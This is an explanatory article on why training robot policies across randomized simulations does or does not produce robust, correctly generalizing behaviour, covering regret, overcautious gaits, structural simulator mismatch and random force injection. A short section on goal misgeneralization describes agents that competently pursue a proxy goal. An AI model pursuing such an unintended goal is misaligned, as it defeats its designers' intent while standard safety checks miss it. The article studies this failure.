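# Where training diversity fails to produce robustness or correct generalization

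## What is training diversity supposed to do, and how can it fail?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a formula chosen by the designers scores the outcome with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations, and today it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode. Many formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Training adjusts the network to raise the policy's average return.

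Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a four-legged robot to walk in this way. Its policy takes 45 numbers as input, including the joint angles and the velocity set by a joystick, and sets target angles for 12 joints. The reward rises when the robot moves as commanded and falls when it slips, tumbles or drives its motors hard. Training took 250 million steps, which would be impractical on a physical robot, so the team used a simulator, a program that computes how a body and its surroundings respond to each action. With 8,192 simulated robots running in parallel, training finished in about eleven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

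A simulator has parameters, such as the mass of each robot leg or the friction of the floor. Setting all of them gives one concrete environment, which researchers who work with games and mazes call a level. The term works equally well for simulated robots. The training distribution is the set of levels that can appear in training, together with the probability of each.

No simulator matches reality exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) describes in detail how a real robot's legs bend under load, its battery voltage drops, and its feet stick and slip in ways that simplified contact models miss. A policy tuned to a single simulated world can depend on that world's errors and then perform worse on the real robot, a loss called the sim-to-real gap.

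### The objective and the reasoning behind it

Domain randomization tries to shrink the gap by training one policy across many simulated worlds. Write ξ for a full setting of the simulator's parameters, p(ξ) for the distribution from which training draws it, and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π in the world with setting ξ. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the objective as finding the policy with the largest

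J(π) = E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

The objective is to maximize the average return over the sampled worlds. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each arm link ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default, and joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default. Most parameters stayed fixed during each episode, while sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step.

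*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) explains why training on varied simulations could prepare a model for the real world. Given enough variability, reality may look to the model like "just another variation". Muratore and colleagues trace this idea to the work of Nick Jakobi in the 1990s. Jakobi added noise to simulated sensors and motors, and argued that a controller that was reliable under enough noise would transfer to the real world, however crude the simulation.

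A policy can handle varied environments in two ways. It can find actions that work in all of them, or it can infer from recent experience which environment it is in and adjust. The second way requires memory. Peng and colleagues measured how much memory helps on a real robot arm. A policy with memory, trained with randomization, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 67% of 12 trials for a randomized policy that saw only the current state. The same memoryless network trained without randomization failed all 10 of its trials. Comparing the two memoryless policies isolates the effect of randomization. The trial counts are small, but the difference between 67% and 0% is large.

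### What diversity has achieved

Early work succeeded with surprisingly little realism. Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with crude random textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. (The detector learned from labelled images instead of rewards, but the argument for variety is the same.) Its error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a gap remained, but the detector was accurate enough for grasping in clutter. Aljalbout and colleagues list later successes of simulation training, including four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that have beaten human champions at racing. Few of these results isolate the effect of randomization, because the same teams usually improved the simulator too.

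Randomization is now routine. *HuMBLE* (2026), which describes a training method for the humanoid robots Atlas and Unitree G1, reports randomizing link masses, joint friction and other body properties so that what the robots learn in simulation transfers to hardware without further training. The paper also shows how people choose what to vary. When the G1 walked with overly stiff ankles on its first hardware runs, the team added rough terrain to the simulation.

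The evidence for variety is clearer in games, because researchers can generate as many levels as they like and hold some back for testing. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels an algorithm generates at random. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels played the first several competently but learned almost nothing that carried over to a random sequence.

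Such tests draw the new levels from the same generator as the training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) also tested agents on levels designed by people, and success on those levels depended heavily on how the generator worked. A robot trained in simulation always faces this second kind of test, because the real world was not produced by its training generator.

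### Regret

Average return is a poor guide to where a policy is falling short, because some levels offer less return than others to any policy at all. Regret corrects for this. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return that the policy gets there. Suppose a walking policy has these invented scores:

| Level | Best achievable return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 100 | 80 | 20 |
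| Wet floor | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Vertical wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return is lowest at the wall, where no policy could do better, and highest on the dry floor, where there is the most room for improvement. The best achievable return is usually unknown outside invented examples, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates regret by training a second agent on the same levels and comparing scores.

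The term "sim-to-real gap" is used in two ways. Aljalbout and colleagues use it for the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the policy's regret in the real world, which is how far its return falls below that of the best possible policy there. A cautious robot that scores 55 in both simulation and reality has no gap by the first definition. If the best real-world policy, with a bolder gait, would score 90, the robot's gap is 35 by the second.

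### What the reasoning assumes

The argument from variety to robustness rests on four assumptions:

1. The real system lies within the range of worlds that training covers.
2. One policy can do well across that whole range.
3. The agent can learn the tasks it meets in training.
4. The variation separates the intended behaviour from rivals that would earn almost the same reward.

The walking robot shows how each can break.

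*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the assumption about range formally, requiring that the real parameters have a nonzero probability under the training distribution. Naik and colleagues' robot shows what can happen when the real conditions fall outside that range. A policy trained only on flat ground, with no randomization, walked well on the flat floor of a lunar-analog hall but fell in nine of ten trials on the side of an incline. Another policy, also trained only on flat ground but with varied friction and body properties, fell in some trials and crossed in others. Varying friction and body properties therefore gave some protection against a change in slope. This fits the looser claim in Lee's graduate lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), that randomization can help when reality falls within or near the trained variations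 but is not guaranteed to help beyond them.

The same team's friction test is weaker evidence than it looks. On wet vinyl, a policy trained on only one friction value fell in three of ten trials, and a policy trained on randomized friction fell in none. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen to the same policy about one time in five.

Which parameters vary matters as much as how widely they vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that even methods that automatically widen the range adapt only the parameters someone selected. When Peng and colleagues fixed the delay between actions but still randomized the other parameters, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. Some differences between simulation and reality have no parameter to vary. If the simulator doesn't model a battery, varying mass or friction won't teach the robot that its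 motors weaken as the voltage drops. A policy can also learn to exploit a flaw that every simulated floor shares, because variety doesn't remove it.

A policy can also fail on conditions inside the training range, because the objective is an average. Suppose a robot trains on 100 equally likely floors, 99 ordinary and one icy, and the best achievable return on each is 100. Policy A scores 100 on every ordinary floor and 0 on the icy one, for an average of 99. Policy B scores 95 on every floor. Domain randomization selects A, and if the real floor is icy, the robot falls. Dennis and colleagues point out that good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular hard configuration. They propose choosing the policy whose largest regret (its shortfall from the best achievable return) is smallest. That rule would select B, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 100 for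 A.

A single policy cannot do well everywhere when different environments call for different actions and the robot cannot tell which environment it is in. For example, a robot should take short, flat steps on ice but long strides on dry rubber. A policy that cannot sense friction has to use one gait for both, and training it on a wide enough range of friction can make it overcautious on ordinary ground. A policy with memory can judge the floor from its first steps, provided the difference in friction affects how the robot moves. But it may struggle to tell a heavier body from weaker motors, because both may affect the robot's sensor readings in much the same way.

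Chen and colleagues proved how well a policy with memory can do in principle. They assume that the real world is one of the simulated ones and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the best average performance across them. For a finite set of worlds, or an infinite set that varies smoothly enough, real-world regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The proof also requires that, in every world, the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. Without this condition, they construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. A robot that falls on its first icy step and cannot stand up violates the condition, and it discovers the ice too late to adapt. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring for walking than for tasks where the agent can recover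 from its mistakes.

Learnability is easier to overlook, because a wide range of training conditions can seem adequate even when an agent can't learn from many of them. Naik and colleagues introduced slopes gradually, training for 200 million steps on flat ground and then for three stages of 50 million steps each, with maximum slopes of 10, 15 and 20 degrees. If they had sampled slopes of up to 60 degrees from the start, an untrained agent would have fallen immediately on most of them whatever it tried, and attempts that all fail the same way provide little training signal. Random sampling can also produce environments that are too easy. Dennis and colleagues note that randomly placed obstacles seldom line up into walls, so an agent may see many random layouts but hardly ever a maze-like one.

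The last assumption concerns what the variation leaves constant. Suppose the robot is trained to walk to a charging dock over thousands of combinations of slope, friction and body mass, but the dock is always against the brightest wall of the room. "Walk to the dock" and "walk to the brightest wall" then earn the same reward on every level. The second is a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Training on another million floors would not separate the two goals, but moving the dock away from the brightest wall would.

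### Failures of capability and failures of goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in a new setting. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently, as when a robot topples on a slope. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues an unintended goal, as when a robot walks confidently to the wrong wall. Breaking any of the assumptions about range, a single policy or learnable tasks mostly produces incompetence. Variation that fails to separate the intended goal from a proxy produces competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a game agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run there and ignored coins placed elsewhere.

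In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) turn the distinction into a test by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new setting. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. If the agent earns low reward and the first explanation fits better, they class the failure as one of goals. They carried out the calculation in a simple grid world. One could judge how well a candidate reward explains the behaviour by training an agent on that reward and calculating how probable the same behaviour then is, but they note that this probability is intractable to compute in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the requirement that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting.

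Some failures are hard to classify. Naik and colleagues' slope-trained policy either crossed the incline or stopped partway and stood still. They suggest that it may have learned in simulation to stand still on slopes to avoid the penalty for falling. Inability does not fully explain the stops, since the policy crossed in other trials. But the designers included the penalty in the reward, so standing still may be an overly cautious way of pursuing the right goal. Ten trials on one incline are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

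The right remedy depends on whether an agent is incompetent or is competently pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. Improving that model should reduce incompetence, but if the agent's notion of reward is wrong, better planning makes it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently. Langosco and colleagues add that incompetence risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The usual safety measurements can miss this entirely. For example, counting falls would reveal no problem with the robot that walks to the wrong wall.

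## Why can randomizing too widely make a policy overcautious?

When a policy cannot determine which environment it is in and mistakes greatly reduce its return, the action with the best average return is one that is safe in almost every environment. That action may be much too cautious for the real robot. An invented example shows how this caution depends on randomization width, which is how far the randomized parameters can vary from their central values.

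### One speed for every world

Suppose a robot falls if it exceeds a safe top speed s, which is drawn uniformly between 1−w and 1+w during training. The robot cannot observe s and must choose one speed v for the whole episode. Its reward is v if it stays up and −2 if it falls.

Below 1−w the robot never falls, so going faster always pays. Between 1−w and 1+w the chance of a fall is (v−1+w)/(2w), and the average return is

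J(v) = v(1+w−v)/(2w) − 2(v−1+w)/(2w).

The slope of this curve is (w−1−2v)/(2w), which is negative at every positive speed as long as w is below 1. Any speed above 1−w therefore lowers the average, and the best speed is 1−w. If falls carry no penalty, the slope becomes (1+w−2v)/(2w). At w = 0.5, this slope is zero at a speed of 0.75, which is above 1−w, so the best policy sometimes falls.

| Width w | Cost of a fall | Best speed | Chance of falling | Average return |
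|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.56 |

Caution therefore depends on the penalty for falling as well as on width. At w = 0.5, any penalty of 0.5 or more keeps the robot at its slowest safe speed. If the real robot's safe speed is 1, a policy trained with that width and penalty runs at half the speed it could. Training still worked correctly, because 0.5 is the best speed for a robot that might be in any of those worlds. A robot that knew s would average 1 at either width, so not knowing s lowers its average by 0.2 per episode at the narrower width and 0.5 at the wider one.

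Not knowing which world it is in is one reason a policy may perform poorly under wide randomization. Another is that training across a wide range is harder, so the algorithm may never find the best policy for that range. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists harder learning and more conservative policies as separate drawbacks of a wider range. A third reason is that some methods score a policy by its performance in its worst worlds, which directly rewards caution.

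### What memory can repair

Memory can reduce a policy's ignorance of its environment. Suppose the robot in the example takes 100 steps, earns a reward equal to its speed at each step, and can work out s from how its feet slip during a first step at speed 0.5. It then runs at s for the other 99 steps and averages 0.995 per step, compared with 0.5 for a robot that never learns s.

Chen and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the average loss per step approaches zero for the best policy with memory. Suppose there are M equally likely worlds, and some policy can identify which world it is in and then act well, losing at most C in each world compared with the best possible policy there. The policy with the best average return then also loses at most C on average. Since a loss is never negative, it loses at most M times C in any single world. The proof therefore only has to construct one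 policy that explores and then acts well.

How much such a policy loses depends on how easily it can tell the worlds apart. If every pair of worlds differs noticeably in the outcome of at least one action, the total loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of the run's length. If some worlds are nearly alike, only the weaker square-root bound holds. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of worlds, no policy can do better than square-root growth. Without memory, a policy cannot identify its world, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink as the run gets longer.

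The width of the training range still matters for a policy with memory. When the simulator covers a continuous range, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that training draws a world close to the real one. In the speed example, the chance of drawing a safe speed within 0.05 of the true value is 25% at w = 0.2 and 10% at w = 0.5, so the wider range makes that term 2.5 times larger. Widening ten independent parameters in the same way would multiply the term by more than 9,000. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller. *Physical AI* notes that, in practice, a range that contains the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

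The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy, however hard that is, and it applies only when the objective is an average. Memory helps only when a policy is overcautious because it doesn't know which environment it is in.

### Harder training

Giving a policy the randomized parameters as an input can help separate the difficulty of training from uncertainty about the environment. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) did this with a simulated one-legged hopper. A single policy trained uniformly over a wide range still did worse than separate policies trained for each setting. Missing information about the parameters cannot explain that gap, but training difficulty is not the only other possible explanation. The separate policies used about 4 billion steps of experience in total, compared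 with roughly 12 million for the paper's own single-policy method, and the wide range included environments in which no policy could hop.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) reports stronger evidence from a robot arm trained to push a box whose centre of mass it could not observe. The team randomized 17 parameters and gave the policy a short history of past states and actions. Ten policies trained on the full range from the start succeeded in 0.02% of simulated pushes and in none of 30 pushes on the real arm. Policies trained with no randomization succeeded in 4 of 30 on the real arm. The team's own method, which widens the range gradually, reached 67% success on the same set of simulated worlds, so the full range was not impossible to learn.

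Testing a policy in its training environments can help distinguish these failures from caution before anyone risks damaging a robot. A cautious policy completes the task slowly across the range it trained on, while a badly trained one fails even there.

Difficulty can also reduce performance gradually. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared five levels of randomization, from none to very wide, on 18 simulated control tasks. They used one set of test worlds close to the central values and another further out. The two widest training ranges covered both sets, yet they did not consistently beat narrower ranges on the outer set. In a finger-spinning task, the narrowest range did well on the outer worlds despite covering none of them. Three different learning algorithms showed the same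 irregular pattern, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them. The team tested only the best of several training runs for each setting, which may hide how often wide ranges made training fail outright.

Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range spreads experience too thinly. Based on their published ranges, if training varies all five parameters independently, only about one episode in 600 under the widest setting has every parameter inside the range of the central test worlds. Under the next-widest setting, about one in 37 does.

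### Objectives that score the worst worlds

A designer can also build in caution directly by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return across the range. In the speed example, this rule selects a speed of 1−w even when falls carry no penalty. At w = 0.5, the robot runs at 0.5 because any faster speed gets zero return in some world, even though 0.75 would have a higher average return.

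Milder versions of worst-case training can have the same effect. EPOpt samples 100 worlds at each round and trains only on the 10 attempts with the lowest returns. In the example with free falls, maximizing the average of the worst tenth also gives a speed of 0.5. When Mozifian and colleagues used EPOpt on the hopper, their range-tuning method settled on a wider range of body sizes than it did with ordinary training. They did not measure whether the hopper moved more cautiously, so the argument that this kind of training causes overcaution rests on the mathematics.

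Memory does not remove this kind of caution. Even if the robot can identify its world, its lowest return is still 0.5, from the world where 0.5 is the limit, so the worst-case rule does not reward speeding up anywhere else. Minimizing the largest regret, as Dennis and colleagues propose, does reward it, because moving slowly in a world that allows a speed of 1.5 leaves a large shortfall. Even without memory, the regret rule selects a speed of 0.75 when falls carry no penalty.

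### A quadruped that did not need randomization

The most detailed evidence on real hardware comes from a four-legged robot called the Laikago. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for it with no randomization of the robot's physics at all, and the policies walked, trotted and paced on the real robot without further training. (In a trot, diagonal legs swing together; in a pace, the legs on one side do.)

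The policies were also robust to changes they had not encountered in training. In simulation, the trotting policies stayed upright with an average of 9 kg of extra load and a control delay of 17 ms. The real robot managed 10 kg and 16 ms. Pacing transferred less well, with tolerance for extra load falling from 20 kg in simulation to 8 kg on the robot. The team tested only one policy per gait on the robot to protect the hardware.

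Peng, Coumans and others had earlier found that similar gaits failed on the same model of robot until the policies adapted on the hardware. Xie and colleagues tested whether two design choices explained the failure. The earlier policies did not receive the body's velocity as an input, and their motor controllers were much stiffer, pulling each joint hard towards its target angle. The team reproduced each choice separately, with somewhat lower stiffness because the original value could make their robot unstable. They then trained versions with and without randomized mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay.

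Every version failed on the real robot. The pacing policies without velocity readings could not control their sideways drift and often fell over, and adding random sideways pushes to training did not fix this. The stiff trotting policies were sensitive to exactly when a foot touched the ground, and the robot sometimes kicked its feet backward. Randomization could not make up for the missing velocity readings or reduce the stiffness of the motors.

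In simulation, randomization bought tolerance to delay and lost tolerance elsewhere. These are averages over three policies:

| Policy | Longest delay | Extra load | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace without velocity, fixed physics | 12 ms | 18 kg | 22 N |
| Pace without velocity, randomized | 38 ms | 9 kg | 13 N |
| Stiff trot, fixed physics | 17 ms | 18 kg | 18 N |
| Stiff trot, randomized | 41 ms | 8 kg | 12 N |

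Tolerance for extra load fell even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. (The 18 kg figure for the stiff trot is uncertain because the three policies varied widely.) The extra tolerance to delay was of little use, since the robot's real delay was normally under 4 ms.

The team then added the same randomization to the well-designed trotting policy, and its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. This is the clearest measurement of overcaution on hardware, because the two policies shared a design and both worked. Neither had memory, so a plausible explanation is that the randomized policy slowed down because it could not tell which conditions it was in. But the experiment does not rule out the possibility that randomization made training harder.

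Randomizing one relevant parameter worked much better. Policies trained without randomization failed once the delay exceeded 17 ms, but a policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 ms, tolerated 32 ms in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should randomize only the parameters that tests show to matter, though they note that faster movements such as running may need more randomization.

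### How wide is too wide?

Modest randomization can lower a policy's training score only slightly. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone learned to balance an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. The resulting policy scored 398 in training, compared with 428 for a policy trained on fixed values. Over 1,000 episodes with varied physics, the randomized policy scored 643 and the fixed one 440. *GzDRL* describes the randomized agent as learning more conservatively, but its lower training score does not by itself show caution, because it trained under more varied conditions.

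*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes disturbing the joint torques directly, but it also compared three widths of randomization for TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid robot. The narrow range varied the mass of each body part by ±20%, the reference range by ±40% and the wide range by ±60%, and most other parameters widened along with it. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s for the narrow range, 0.201 m/s for the reference range and 0.265 m/s for the wide range.

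The narrow range did worst, so too little variety did more harm here than too much. Cha and colleagues attribute the damage from excessive width to conservative behaviour. If this is right, the policy's memory did not remove that caution. However, an error in speed does not show whether the robot walked too slowly or just less accurately. Sideways and turning performance hardly changed with width, which suggests that the best range depends on the task.

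Racing makes it easy to see how much speed a policy loses by being cautious. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues trained policies for a model car on a 17-metre track in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025). The reward was progress along the track, with a penalty for leaving it equal to the reward for about one metre of progress. They multiplied either the tyre friction alone or all the car's physical parameters by random factors with a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10%, and measured each policy over 20 laps.

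As the friction range widened, the laps became slower and the car strayed less far off the track, as expected if the policy was becoming more cautious. Randomizing every parameter made the laps slower still, but the car also strayed further than when only friction was randomized. Caution cannot explain the extra straying, since a more cautious policy should leave the track less. One possible explanation is that randomizing every parameter made training harder. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's lack of memory, which prevents it from adapting to the car it is driving, but they did not train a version with memory to check. The policy they chose for later tests, with 2% friction randomization, beat an expert human driver's average lap by 0.17 seconds.

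A wide range does not always slow a robot down. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports unusually wide ranges for a few parameters, and policies trained with and without them performed about equally well in simulation. One possible reason is that a designer sets the variation in friction or mass, whereas w in the speed example measures variation in the safe speed. A car's maximum safe speed on a flat bend grows with the square root of friction, so varying friction between 64% and 144% of its normal value moves the safe speed only between 80% and 120%. A parameter that has no effect on the best action can vary widely without making the policy cautious.

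### Methods that tune the width

Since the best width is hard to guess, several methods adjust it during training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which gives every parameter its own range. The method regularly tests the policy at one limit of a parameter's range and moves that limit outwards if the policy performs well enough. The paper measures overall width by entropy, which for a uniform range is the logarithm of its length, so doubling every range adds about 0.69 per parameter.

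Tiboni and colleagues turn the same idea into an optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the highest-entropy distribution on which the policy still succeeds at a chosen rate, which they set at 50%. It limits how far the distribution can move in one update and backtracks if success drops too low. It needs no separate tests because it reuses ordinary training episodes to estimate how the policy would do on a slightly wider distribution.

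On the real box-pushing arm, DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, LSDR (the range-learning method of Mozifian and colleagues) in 14, and automatic domain randomization in 8. The difference between 14 and 18 could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that widening the range gradually works better than starting wide. DORAEMON beat a fixed wide range in each of six other simulated tasks, even where its range eventually grew to the same width. The order in which the policy trained on the simulated environments therefore mattered, as well as the final range.

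LSDR starts from a wide range and shifts training towards worlds where the policy earns high returns, with a penalty that stops it from settling on a few easy ones. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the range fixed and samples more often where the policy behaves differently than in a reference world, which tends to pick out the worlds it finds difficult. In a simulated lunar landing task with engine strengths from 8 to 20, training only on weak engines, from 8 to 11, produced better landings across the whole range than uniform sampling did.

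Both approaches beat uniform sampling, probably because each suited the range it sampled from. The landing task becomes impossible below a strength of 7.5, but its range excluded those values, so even the hardest worlds were solvable and useful for training. The hopper's range included absurd values such as a negative body size, and extra practice there would have been wasted.

Even when the width is tuned automatically, the designer must still decide how much caution is acceptable. In the speed example where falls are heavily penalized, the policy always runs at 1−w. If the designer counts any speed of at least 0.8 as a success, a method like DORAEMON stops widening the range at w = 0.2. If 0.5 is good enough, it continues to w = 0.5 and produces a slower robot. Tiboni and colleagues saw this tradeoff in a simulated hopping task, where performance fell about as far as the success threshold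 allowed while the range grew.

These methods can also simulate robots unlike any real one. As published, automatic domain randomization and DORAEMON both draw each parameter independently, so a heavy robot can have the inertia of a light one. Lee warns that a policy can learn the wrong lessons from inconsistent combinations, and recommends ranges that account for how parameters depend on one another.

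Unlike methods that fit the range to measurements, these methods need no data from the real robot. That makes them convenient, but success in simulation cannot show which kinds of robustness the hardware needs. On a robot like the Laikago, such a method could keep widening the range of delays as long as the policy still met the success threshold. The policy could end up slower because it was trained to tolerate delays several times longer than any the robot normally has.

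## What happens when reality differs in a way the simulator cannot express?

No range of parameters, however wide, can reproduce an effect that the simulator's equations leave out or describe with the wrong formula. For example, if a simulator treats a leg that bends as perfectly rigid, correcting a parameter such as the leg's mass will not make it bend. This is a structural mismatch, which Aljalbout and colleagues list separately from wrong parameter values.

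### Gears, springs, mud and delays

Gear friction is a well-measured example. The widely used simulators MuJoCo and Isaac Gym give each joint a constant amount of friction plus an amount proportional to its speed. In *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024), Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues tested four geared motors on a pendulum and found that friction also rises with load, because the gear teeth press harder against each other. Friction also falls once the joint starts to move. The simulators' formula has no parameter for either effect.

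For each motor, the team searched for the parameter values that best reproduced its recorded movements, first with the standard formula and then with five richer ones. On recordings held back from the search, the best of the richer formulas cut the error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. The standard formula already had its best-fitting values, so its extra error came from its form.

Randomizing the constant part of the friction does not solve the problem. Suppose a knee has 1 Nm of friction when the leg swings freely and 3 Nm when it carries the body. Training that draws one constant between 1 and 3 Nm for each episode covers both values, but never a knee whose friction triples whenever the foot lands. A policy with memory might estimate the friction correctly during the swing, only for that estimate to be wrong when the foot lands. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance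 Observers* (2026) notes that adaptation methods in general still depend on the variations represented during training or adaptation.

Gears also have backlash, a little free play between the teeth, so a joint lags briefly when its motor reverses. They can show hysteresis too, meaning the torque depends on both the joint's current position and how it got there. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara et al., 2026) argues that friction and backlash dominate the torque in joints with high gear ratios, and that no simple change of parameters captures them.

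Soft ground causes similar trouble, because mud gives way under the feet and keeps the footprint. Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* that policies trained in simulation still did not work on soft ground, especially at high speed.

Whether a mismatch is structural depends on the simulator. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning*, list response delays, aerodynamics and contact effects among the gaps that randomization cannot fix. But Cha and colleagues randomize delay by holding each action in a buffer before the simulated robot carries it out. With the buffer, the simulator can represent delay and only its length is unknown, at least if the real delay is roughly constant.

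### Randomized parameters as disturbances

Cha and colleagues give a general argument for why randomizing parameters has limited reach. It starts from the equation that a simulator solves to move a robot. Write q for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities, q̈ for their accelerations, s for the full state of the simulation and p for its parameters. Then

M(q; p)q̈ + C(q, q̇; p) + G(q; p) + τ_contact(s; p) = τ_output(τ_input, s; p).

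The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the robot's mass. C covers effects of motion such as centrifugal force, G covers gravity, and τ_contact covers contact with the ground. The right-hand side is the torque the motors deliver when the policy commands τ_input.

Next, split every term into its value at the default parameters, marked with a bar, and the change that p causes, marked with a tilde. The mass term becomes M̄q̈ + M̃q̈, for example. By default the motors deliver exactly what the policy commands, so the right-hand side becomes τ_input + τ̃_motor. Moving all the changes to the right gives

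M̄q̈ + C̄ + Ḡ + τ̄_contact = τ_input + τ_DR(s; p), where

τ_DR = τ̃_motor − M̃q̈ − C̃ − G̃ − τ̃_contact.

(The paper prints the motor term with a minus sign, but this does not affect the argument.)

The left-hand side now describes the default robot. Training with parameters p is therefore equivalent to training the default robot while an extra torque, τ_DR, disturbs its joints. For example, if randomization raises a joint's inertia from 2 to 3, the equation 3q̈ = τ is equivalent to 2q̈ = τ − q̈. The heavier joint moves exactly like the default one with an added torque that opposes its acceleration. Extra damping likewise acts as a torque that opposes velocity.

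Each allowed value of p produces a disturbance to the default robot. The simulator's equations fix the form of these disturbances, and randomization only selects among them. The real robot can also be written as the default robot plus some disturbance. If an allowed value of p produces that disturbance, the real robot is one of the possible training worlds. Otherwise, no amount of widening the randomization range will include it.

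Suppose the real joints contain springs that pull them towards their starting angles with a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian. If a joint is held still 0.1 radians from its starting angle, its spring applies a torque of 25 Nm. Changing the simulated inertia adds no torque because the joint isn't accelerating, and changing the damping adds none because it isn't moving. Changing a link's mass does add a torque, but one that depends on the link's position relative to gravity instead of the joint's distance from its starting angle. Randomizing inertia, damping and mass therefore can't reproduce the spring.

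Policies often transfer successfully even when the real gap falls outside the family, so Cha and colleagues' claim that the gap must belong to it is too strong. *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* describes a four-legged robot that trained only in simulation, without encountering ground that deforms, and then walked on mud and snow. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' results if slow walking tolerates a sinking foot better than running does. Belonging to the family is better understood as a condition for guarantees such as the one Chen and colleagues proved.

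A policy can fail even when reality is close to the simulated family. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a decision problem with a limit on unsafe behaviour, in which every simulated world is as close to the real one as desired. The policy with the highest reward respects the limit in simulation but breaks it in reality, because the simulators slightly underestimate how unsafe its actions are. Changing the mix of simulated worlds doesn't help. A small structural mismatch may only slow a walking robot slightly, but it can cause a policy to break a strict safety limit.

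### Disturbing the motion without modelling the cause

If missing physics acts like an unknown torque, a designer can add random torques directly and leave the physical parameters alone. This is random force injection. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested it on a real robot arm. They set the simulator's parameters to fixed values, based partly on measurements of the arm, and then added a random force f to the equation of motion at every time step:

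M(q)v̇ + c(q, v) = τ + contact forces + f,

where v is velocity and c collects the other forces that arise from motion and gravity. The random forces average zero. They push the arm into states it would not otherwise reach, and the policy learns to recover. It doesn't need to know whether friction, a loose gear or a wrong mass caused the deviation.

Applying random forces also takes much less work than randomizing parameters. It required choosing 7 to 13 ranges and took a few hours to tune, while randomizing parameters required 31 to 67 ranges, depending on the task, and took several days.

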